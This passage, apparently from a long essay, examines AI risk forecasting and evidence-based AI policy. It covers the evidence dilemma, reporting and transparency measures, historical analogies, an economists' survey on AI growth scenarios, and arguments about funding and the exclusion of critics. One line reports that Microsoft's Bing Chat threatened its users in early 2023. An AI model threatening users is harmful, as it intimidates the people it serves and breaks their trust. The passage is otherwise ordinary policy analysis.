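A vote on a policy doesn't by itself reveal how likely the legislator thinks an accident is, although advocates of models often make the stronger claim that every policy implies a probability. If a reporting law costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by a tenth, rejecting it to save money makes sense only if the accident has less than a 1% chance. If the law would cut the chance by only a hundredth, rejecting it makes sense at any chance below 10%. A legislator could also reject the law on principle, such as the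 principle that the state owes citizens a better justification. But anyone who defends the vote by its consequences must accept some combination of these figures, and a model makes it possible to ask which combination they accept.

A written forecast with mistakes can also be better than a policymaker's unwritten hunch, because critics can find the mistakes, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* timelines model. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, and notes that scientists often use theories to decide which data to collect. In AI forecasting, for example, the dispute over accelerating time horizons shows that longer tasks would be worth measuring.

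Writing a guess down doesn't make it more accurate, though. An official who vaguely and correctly thinks a disaster is unlikely would be worse off after adopting a precise estimate of 30%. The argument supports publishing and criticising models, but it doesn't show how much anyone should believe them.

### When evidence may come too late

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, named the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI capabilities suddenly leap ahead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work.

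The idea has spread widely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, quotes the dilemma in full and builds on it. So does Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. Google DeepMind still defers some risks until it knows more about the capabilities behind them, because the worry may prove unfounded. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves granted in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late.

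Models are a large part of what anyone knows about future dangers from AI. Bengio and colleagues report robust data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but they say the evidence on risks from capabilities that don't exist yet comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who expect AGI soon for relying on stories and ad hoc models instead of the kind of evidence that policymakers normally require. That description may be fair, but a government that excludes such material still has to make some assumption about AGI.

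Other industries have methods for estimating the risk of accidents that have not happened. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends several, including the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear plants. Engineers work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident and multiply the failure rates of the parts, using long records for components such as pumps and valves. An AI analyst can map out failures in the same way but would have to guess most of the rates, as Carlsmith did.

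A simple calculation shows what the dilemma depends on. In this example, a strict rule costs $1 billion and prevents a $100 billion harm if the government adopts it in time. A government that waits pays for the rule only if it sees a warning in time, and half of all warnings come too late. A reporting law costing $50 million would cut the share of late warnings from half to a tenth. If the harm has a 5% chance of occurring, waiting without reports has an expected cost of 0.05 × (0.5 × $1 billion + 0.5 × $100 billion), or about $2.5 billion. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, assuming no false alarms.

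| Policy | If the harm has a 5% chance | If the harm has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the strict rule now | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Wait without reports | $2,525 million | $51 million |
| Require reports, then wait for a warning | $595 million | $61 million |

If the chance of harm is 5%, requiring reports is by far the cheapest policy, because it avoids most of the danger of waiting and the cost of a strict rule that will probably be unnecessary. At 0.1%, the reports cost slightly more than they save. Waiting with reports and waiting without them cost the same when the chance of harm is about 1 in 800. The case for gathering evidence therefore holds over a very wide range of probabilities, but not all of them.

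People also need a model to interpret the absence of harm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. If a real danger would have had a 60% chance of producing evidence by now, seeing none lowers the estimate to about 4%. If that chance was only 5%, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. A lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked in the right places and would have heard what others found.

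### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that nobody can count on the existing evidence to reveal the dangers of AI. They describe six biases in that evidence. The most direct is selective disclosure. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. A second bias is that researchers study what is easy to measure. They can easily check whether a language model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler associations persist after developers have trained the statements away. A third bias favours dangers with a precedent, although systems can work well for years before a disaster, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did for nine missions before it exploded.

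The other three biases concern who does the research. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries, so they may overlook problems such as caste prejudice in India. Their values matter too. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any possible negative effect. It also cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies.

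These biases are good reasons not to treat the published evidence as complete, but much weaker reasons to believe any forecast of catastrophe, because several of them concern harms that exist today. If a test misses caste prejudice, for example, the remedy is a better test. Selective disclosure also affects the forecasts, since the strongest claims about automated AI research start from figures that the companies chose to release.

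Casper and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation limits how they go about it, and their comparison is the nutrition label. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. For process regulation they think the opposite holds, because a label or a report is how people become less ignorant. They propose fifteen measures, grouped here by what they would achieve:

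| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Know what exists | Government AI institutes; registration of advanced systems; documents on each system's purpose and scale; records of computing power |
| Look for danger | Risk assessments by the developer; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks; documents on security; documents on shutdown procedures |
| Learn from use | Monitoring reports after release; reports of serious incidents; labels on AI-generated content |
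| Make the documents count | Full access for authorities and redacted versions for the public; courts that can compare a developer's documents with its competitors'; protection for whistleblowers |

The strongest argument for making these measures compulsory is legal. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. Without a duty to investigate and record dangers, a careful company creates evidence against itself, which gives careless companies an advantage that a general requirement removes.

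Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that developers may find the measures burdensome. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This answer is weaker for small developers, who have made fewer promises and have fewer lawyers. The second objection is that reports will lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if legislators found the reports persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is mostly right, although a legislature can overreact to a frightening report as easily as to a frightening forecast.

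Casper and colleagues call the measures "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on which danger worries people. But the case for the measures still depends partly on probabilities. The table of expected costs shows that even cheap reporting isn't worth its cost if the danger is unlikely enough. This is a small concession, because few people in the debate are confident that the danger is that unlikely.

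In February 2025, by one count, the European Union had nine of the fifteen measures fully in place and five partly in place. The United Kingdom and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government institute. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) reports that since August 2025, EU law has also required providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may pose.

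### How far the two camps agree

Casper and colleagues' main targets included a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones too vague to act on. They also complained that five of its authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had not disclosed their ties to companies.

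Bommasani and nineteen co-authors published a fuller version in *Science* in July 2025, this time disclosing several authors' company ties. It is much closer to its critics' position. They warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for evidence to delay action, and say that policymakers "should not remain idle" while evidence is missing. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, and monitor harms afterwards. They would also legally protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, since many companies' terms of service forbid it. One of the co-authors is Arvind Narayanan, so even a leading critic of extinction probabilities supports many of the measures that people worried about extinction want.

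The remaining differences are mostly about degree. Bommasani and his co-authors want governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. The *Science* article also warns against relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that these are poor proxies for danger but defend them for process rules, where a mistake usually means some unnecessary paperwork.

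The *Science* article doesn't exclude models either. It notes that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and macroeconomic forecasts. For AI, it suggests if-then protocols, which state in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on such a protocol. But it works only if the evidence appears early enough for the government to respond, and estimating whether it will requires a forecast.

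Support for measures that produce evidence has kept growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers for more "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from the leading developers. Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor were in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations.

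### Tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone

Casper and colleagues print three anonymous statements that call for more evidence before action, and invite readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a physicist who opposed climate action in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The statements sound alike, but whether it was reasonable to ask for more evidence depends on how much already existed.

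By 1965, researchers had compared large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry was casting doubt on a harm that scientists had already measured. It is fair to compare people who demand more evidence of AI harms to the tobacco industry when the harm is something like fraud with cloned voices. The comparison doesn't fit extinction or an intelligence explosion, because nobody has measured any such harm, and a person who asks for evidence of one isn't denying evidence that already exists.

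Hiscott acknowledges that some heads of AI companies stress the danger, whereas tobacco companies denied it. She mentions the cynical explanation that these executives want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. Since both denial and alarm can serve a company's interests, neither is much of a guide to the size of the risk.

Climate change in the 1980s is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted damage before they could clearly detect it. The ozone layer is closer still. In 1974 two chemists calculated that the gases in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, and scientists reported the hole over Antarctica only in 1985. The models of the time had not predicted a hole there, but they were right about the danger and the remedy, and the government acted sensibly in relying on them despite their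 flaws.

The ozone models had better foundations than any AI forecast, though. Chemists could test in a laboratory how chlorine breaks down ozone, and other scientists could measure the gases in the air. Researchers can also test parts of the AI forecasts, such as whether AI tools speed up engineers, but they still lack the kind of theory that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change all proved to be real dangers, so they can't show how often people who ask for more evidence turn out to be right. In 1977, after rats fed saccharin developed bladder tumours, American regulators proposed banning the sweetener. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label and ordered more research. It dropped the label requirement in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the tumours in rats didn't indicate a danger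 to people. The label and the research, the sort of measures Casper and colleagues recommend, cost far less than a mistaken ban would have.

The historical cases therefore support looking for danger before anyone has proved it exists. Most of the fifteen measures would make sense even if *AI 2027* and every similar model had never existed. A lack of evidence doesn't prove that AI is safe, but it also doesn't favour one forecast of disaster over another. A model deserves weight only if its parts have been tested, its predictions have succeeded, or its critics accept its assumptions.

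### Forecasting the economy under three scenarios

A model that nobody can yet test may still help by separating questions that people usually treat as one. Someone who predicts an economic boom from AI is making one claim about what AI will be able to do and another about how the economy will respond. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about each separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They used conditional forecasts, which predict one thing on the assumption that another happens.

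The survey's three scenarios describe different levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, can do years of research in months or days, and writes books worthy of prizes. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios cover only abilities, so respondents had to judge for themselves how fast businesses would adopt the technology.

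The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. These are the median forecasts of annual economic growth in the United States, which was about 2.4% over the five years to 2025:

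| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts look almost like business as usual, partly because most respondents thought rapid progress unlikely. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and would add one percentage point to growth, it raises average expected growth by only 0.14 points. A finance ministry that saw only the 2.5% growth forecast would not know that the same economists expected a quite different economy in one plausible case. They thought rapid progress would cut the share of adults who work or look for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of that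 fall, or about 10 million people, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

Karger and colleagues also found that economists' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist's own range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%. If the finding about why forecasts differ is right, better measurements of AI's time horizon would leave most of the dispute unsettled, and evidence on how quickly businesses turn new abilities into output would do more to resolve it.

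The forecasts themselves deserve only modest weight. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) completed the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent but couldn't adjust for respondents' interest in AI. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has long worried about AI, paid for the study, although the results are not alarmist.

The economists' reasoning is also open to question. They most often explained their low growth forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Those are sensible comparisons for AI as a tool, but the AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the work of reorganising a business to use it, which an electric motor could not. Some economists have discussed annual growth of around 30% from AI that can replace people this broadly, and no group's median forecast was close to that.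 The respondents may have had good reasons, such as shortages of energy and chips, or they may have found it hard to imagine the world they were asked to assume.

The researchers also asked about six policies. Economists expected retraining for displaced workers to bring a few more people into the labour force, and about twice as many if AI progress is rapid. About 72% of the economists supported retraining. They expected a government job guarantee to have a larger effect, but only 14% supported it, compared with 57% of the public. Those preferences reflect views about cost and the proper role of government as well as forecasts.

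At most one of the three scenarios will come true by 2030, so nobody will ever score the forecasts that assumed the other two. If progress is slow or moderate, for example, the economists' estimates of what rapid progress would do by 2030 will remain untested.

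## How models can confer authority and shut out critics

People who can't check a forecast against events judge it by other signs, such as equations, technical language and the standing of its authors. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists separate science from whatever they don't want to count as science. They do this to gain authority, money or independence, and they move the boundary depending on whom they are competing with. In Gieryn's best-known example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he argued with the clergy, but theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared scientists with engineers.

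In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter concluded that officials rely heavily on calculation mostly when other people distrust them. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," he wrote. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit analysis more rigorous when railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its dams. By contrast, British actuaries of the 1850s, who could rely on their standing as gentlemen, told Parliament that no fixed rule could replace their judgement.

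AI forecasting is a young field without a professional body or an agreed method, so on Porter's account we should expect it to use a lot of numbers. But a published calculation, unlike a gentleman's judgement, also gives opponents something to attack. This helps them only if they can check the calculation and somebody listens to what they find.

### Numbers that look like measurements

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. His table lists an asteroid or comet impact at about one in a million and AI at one in ten. The asteroid figure comes from astronomical observations and the AI figure from Ord's judgement, but the table presents them in the same way. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

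People who repeat an estimate rarely include such warnings. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction. His estimate also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia.

The German watchdog AlgorithmWatch calls this "false precision". In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp add that values which are hard to count lose weight once others have numbers. They blame longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. On that figure, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives on average, while a citizen's right to appeal against an automated decision has no comparable number.

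The figure of ten million lives comes almost entirely from counting future people rather than from the forecast. Someone who accepts the same cut in risk but counts only the eight billion people alive today would get a figure of eight lives. Critics can therefore reject the moral premise without disputing any probability.

Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that forecasters neglect dangers with complicated causes. They give the example of human rights violations that weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat. They acknowledge that nobody has yet done the research to show how common this bias is.

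Experiments offer some evidence that mathematics impresses people. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to judge the quality of the research in two real abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. One abstract included a sentence he had added, with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense there. If the equation had no effect, about half the participants should have rated that abstract higher. About six in ten of those with degrees in the humanities and social sciences did, compared with slightly under half of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

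The effect is fairly small, and people trained to read equations didn't show it. A more dramatic result has not held up. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that a simple chart, which only repeated the text, raised the share of people who believed in a drug from 68% to 97%. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen ran four replications with 623 people in all and found that the chart made the text no more persuasive. (Journals have since retracted many of Wansink's other papers.)

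In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people on whether admitting uncertainty makes a source less credible. Adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly, which makes fear of losing trust a weak reason to leave the range out. None of these experiments tested legislators reading AI forecasts, so the claim that numbers give those forecasts undue influence is still an inference.

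### Asking critics for a model of their own

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that he had asked people worried about AI for a mathematical model of how it would end the world. Such models exist for epidemics and climate change, but he said nobody had shown him one for AI, and he urged them to publish in journals. Two years later *AI 2027* was published with a supporting simulation, and other critics complained that its numbers were guesses.

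Both complaints have some merit, and mostly different people made them. Together, however, they leave worried people with no acceptable way to argue, because a warning is dismissed as unserious if it has no model and as made up if it has one. This resembles Tyndall's moving boundary, except that no single person has to move it.

Forecasters and philanthropists both ask their critics to propose a better alternative. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) recalls a 2018 interview with William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. He said that before he could recommend trying to shift power in society, he would need an argument that some particular way of opposing inequality was the best thing to do. A critic who thinks the ranking of causes leaves out power must then first argue for a cause within that ranking. *AI 2027* made a friendlier version of this demand by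 offering prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

Whether the demand is fair depends on what the critic claims. Finding a mistake in a calculation doesn't require a better calculation, and titotal could show that several curves fit METR's data without endorsing any of them. But a critic who tells a government to ignore a forecast and adopt some other policy usually relies on a forecast too, and when they do, it is reasonable to ask what that forecast is.

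### Vocabulary and values as the price of entry

Critics may also have to adopt a field's language before anyone takes them seriously. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who doubts that AGI is coming, describes this from private AI policy discussions he has attended. He reports that people who question what AI can do first apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. Using words from outside the shared policy vocabulary marks the speaker as an outsider. Participants treat "safety" as neutral but a question about the power of AI companies as political.

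This account comes from one participant, who took a side in the dispute and gives no names or counts. But he describes the people he met as friendly and well-meaning, which makes him more credible. Such habits can exclude people even if nobody intends it.

Cremer and Kemp, writing as insiders at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk respectively, make a more detailed case about values. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. They trace this approach to three beliefs: total utilitarianism (we should create as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is), transhumanism (there is value in people becoming something more than human) and strong longtermism (the far future takes priority over the present).

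These beliefs became part of the field's basic definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term to include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

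Later definitions use vaguer terms, such as lost "value" or "potential". Cremer and Kemp think this can make matters worse, because readers can reject or allow for a researcher's values only if they know what those values are. Vague definitions also make probability estimates unclear. Two researchers who disagree about how much lost potential meets the definition can give different estimates while agreeing about everything that will happen.

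Their evidence that most people reject these values is thinner. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that few people would want to convert planets into computers.

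Cremer and Kemp also argue that these values affect policy. Ord considered AI the greatest risk of the century and accepted that slowing it down could help, but his book recommended research on making advanced AI safe. They attribute this choice to an attachment to a high-technology future, though Ord may instead have thought a slowdown was unachievable. The field's values evidently didn't rule out slowing down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Cremer and Kemp list among the institutions that technology billionaires support, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

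As a remedy, they propose separating the question of how likely a given disaster is from the question of which futures are worth having. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly did this by defining extinction only by the number of survivors. A person can estimate the chance of that without having any opinion about posthumans.

A leaked document shows how agreement could have become a formal criterion. According to *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023), some leaders at the Centre for Effective Altruism drafted a system in 2019 for scoring people who attended its conferences, partly on whether they were "value-aligned". The draft gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI or for the movement's own organisations. The person behind the draft told Cremer that it was later discarded. The document is evidence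 of what some leaders considered, but not that anyone lost a place or a grant because of a score.

### AGI as a trump card

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued more broadly in 2025 that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and so important that it takes priority over everything else. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so building data centres and letting AGI solve it is more likely to work.

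Whether the bet makes sense depends on how likely AGI is to find a solution, how soon it would find one, and how much damage the data centres would do first. Someone who promises unlimited benefit can avoid these questions, as can someone who warns of extinction.

The institute also worries that AGI makes people with technical skills look like experts on everything. It wants nurses, for instance, to have a say in how hospitals use AI. In one case it cites, researchers announced in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory guided by AI had discovered more than 40 new materials, and two materials chemists then pointed out systematic errors. The case shows why knowledge of a particular field matters, but the chemists did get a hearing within weeks.

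"All other arguments" is an exaggeration. The EU's AI Act deals largely with present uses of AI, and legislators wrote it while companies were promising AGI. The institute also relies on the sort of evidence it criticises, expert opinion about an unprecedented event. It cites a poll in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That result doesn't show how soon other methods might succeed.

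Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined how such arguments are built. They used discourse analysis, a close reading guided by fixed questions, on one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. For each text, they asked what future it describes, whose values and interests it puts first, how it presents science and technology, and how far it suggests people can still change course.

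| Text | The future it describes | Whom it trusts and blames | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | Superintelligent AI may wipe out humanity | Blames AI companies and researchers for not taking the danger seriously | A halt or strict international control |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) | Technology brings abundance | Trusts entrepreneurs and markets, blames regulators and pessimists | Freedom from regulation |
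| Research philosophy, Distributed AI Research Institute (2022) | Technology serves marginalised communities | Trusts those communities, blames technocrats and markets | The right to refuse harmful systems |

Andreessen's manifesto is the clearest case of exclusion. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, it associates critics with Luddites and communists and treats optimism as a moral duty. A reader who accepts this has no need to examine what a cautious person says about a particular risk.

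Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps present the path of AI as already determined, which narrows the choices governments consider. Their findings only partly support this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an "off switch" for AI development, which makes sense only if people can still stop it, and the Distributed AI Research Institute explicitly treats AI as something communities can reject. Oldenburg and Papyshev analyzed the arguments in one text per camp and did not study officials, so they can't show that any government considered fewer options as a result.

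### Models that outsiders can't audit

Complicated models can protect their authors from criticism even when all the details are public. The *AI 2027* team published its code, but checking it took someone who could program, understood the statistics and had weeks to spare. Lifland thought almost none of the scenario's commenters had even looked at the write-up, and each could have assumed someone else had.

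Cremer describes a similar habit among effective altruists in general. Many are young and afraid of sounding stupid, so they defer to senior members and assume the movement's best thinkers have worked out the details. If she is right, publishing a model's code may raise the model's reputation before anyone has read the code.

Simpler models are easier to check but may leave out things that matter. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) accepts a critic's point that methods for estimating existential risk face a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argues that the field could easily improve on both. The later AI Futures Model supports this argument, since it is both more careful and easier to explore than its predecessor. Secrecy is a harder problem than complexity, because even a skilled outsider cannot check the analysis that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

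### Overlapping circles, and the pressure on two critics

The people who write, fund and review work on existential risk often know each other, and a few donors have paid for much of that work. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of the grants concerned existential risk. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $14 million to the institute where Cremer worked. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune at Skype, co-founded the centre where Kemp worked.

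Kemp told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with a particular ideology favour, perhaps unconsciously, the ideas that suit them. "You have to speak that language", he said, to rise in the hierarchy and get more money. The grants are documented, but their effect on researchers' conclusions has not been established. Donors may change what people write, or they may pick people who already agree with them. Both lead to more models built on the donors' assumptions, but only the first suppresses a view.

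Müller and Spielkamp present a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy as a channel of influence on government. The fellowship placed a technology specialist with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The connection is documented, but Müller and Spielkamp don't identify a decision that the fellow changed.

The best-documented case of pressure on critics concerns *Democratising Risk*. Cremer writes that before the paper appeared, some effective altruists urged her and Kemp not to publish it. They feared that it would put off donors and that the institutions where the two worked might not survive. Cremer and Kemp spent months defending their claims. Some readers objected to the word "elitist", and one complaint was that the paper wasn't "loving enough". In a forum post that accompanied the preprint, Cremer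 and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors through disagreements over it.

Afterwards, about a dozen people thanked Cremer privately for speaking up or admitted they had kept quiet. One wrote that they had been "too cowardly" to post in public for fear of being "canceled". Another said someone had marked them as a troublemaker who shouldn't get funding. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a forum post by an anonymous group of effective altruists, also described open criticism as a serious risk to people's careers and funding.

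These accounts differ in strength. Cremer's report that people urged her not to publish is first-hand, specific and made under her own name. The private messages are evidence that some people felt afraid, but outsiders can't check whether anyone was refused a grant for dissent. The fears about donations concern what might happen if the paper came out, and don't show that any donor withdrew money.

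It is even harder to know how many other critics gave up. Unwritten papers leave no trace, so a lack of examples proves neither that researchers feel free to speak nor that they are afraid to. If it counted as proof of fear, no evidence could ever count against the claim that researchers are afraid. An anonymous survey could help by asking researchers whether they had dropped a criticism and why.

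Critics also replied to Cremer on substance. In Griffes's thread *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), a reader called JWS found some of her concerns very legitimate but objected to a few "potshots" in her article. Others opposed her proposed reforms, which included democratic control over grants. One such reply is the forum post *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, which the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) lists beside its interview with her and Kemp.

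Donors don't owe strangers a vote on how they spend their own money. That argument has much less force once a donor's favoured forecast becomes the basis for a law. Cremer and Kemp's case for wider participation is strongest there, because everyone has to obey the law and bears the risk if it fails.

Other critics of AI also have funders. The Distributed AI Research Institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Anyone who discounts a forecast because Open Philanthropy paid for it should apply the same discount to work that these foundations fund.

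### Shutting out people who fear AI

People who worry about catastrophe also get dismissed without an argument, most often with the label "science fiction." Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told MIT Technology Review that choosing to work on AGI in order to do the most good was like wanting to think about "the science fiction scenario" instead of real people. Her point about priorities deserves an answer. But writers imagined submarines and video calls before anyone built them, so we can't judge how likely a danger is from its appearance in fiction.

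In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate while other communities were left out. It proposed that one side stop talking, although that side included many academic researchers with no company to promote.

Even Salvaggio, who describes how sceptics have to apologise, opens his article by comparing an AGI conference to a church service for someone else's faith. The comparison puts people worried about AI on the religious side of the boundary between science and religion, the oldest in Gieryn's account. Salvaggio may find their confidence excessive, but calling it faith doesn't identify which of their reasons is wrong.

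Some dismissals come from people in power. In October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears, White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, but that would not show that Clark's fears are unfounded.

Critics also object that warnings about AI lack peer review. This is a fair reason to be cautious about blog posts and scenarios, which don't have to pass review before publication. But it is out of date as a general objection, since *Science* published a warning about extreme AI risks by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in May 2024. Reviewers also can't verify a forecast of the 2030s. The objection applies equally to critics' own work, because *Democratising Risk* first circulated as a preprint, and the AI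 Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch publish their own reports.

Calling an argument "not evidence-based" is a more serious charge, and sometimes a correct one. It excludes people unfairly when the person making the charge never says what evidence would be enough, or demands evidence only for forecasts of harm.

### Critics who got a hearing

Much evidence counts against the idea that the field shuts out critics. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism held a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The same year, the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed with his cryptocurrency fortune, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. After his companies collapsed, Open Philanthropy ran its own contest on AI. In 2023 it gave first prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon and to another attacking a popular argument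 for sudden loss of control over AI.

Cremer and Kemp also got a hearing. Their preprint drew 253 comments on the effective altruism movement's forum and was published in 2024 as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by researchers at Kemp's own centre. Cremer's later article appeared in Vox's Future Perfect, a section she lists among the recipients of the movement's money. The article carried a disclosure that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had given the section a grant.

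Cremer answers that the movement congratulated itself on its openness and "kept everything that actually could have made a difference just as it was". Her complaint is about power, and comments and prizes don't refute it, because an organisation can publish every critic and still let the same few people decide.

The successful critics argued in the field's own terms. The prize-winning essays used its language of probabilities and timelines, and titotal, whom the *AI 2027* team paid for his corrections, criticised the team's model in equations and code. Cremer wanted to change who makes the decisions, and she says none of her suggestions was adopted. These few cases suggest that the field listens more readily to critics who dispute its numbers than to those who question who chooses them. They can't establish this, because almost every institution resists proposals to redistribute power, and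 some of Cremer's may have been bad ideas.

### Why a model's use doesn't settle whether it is right

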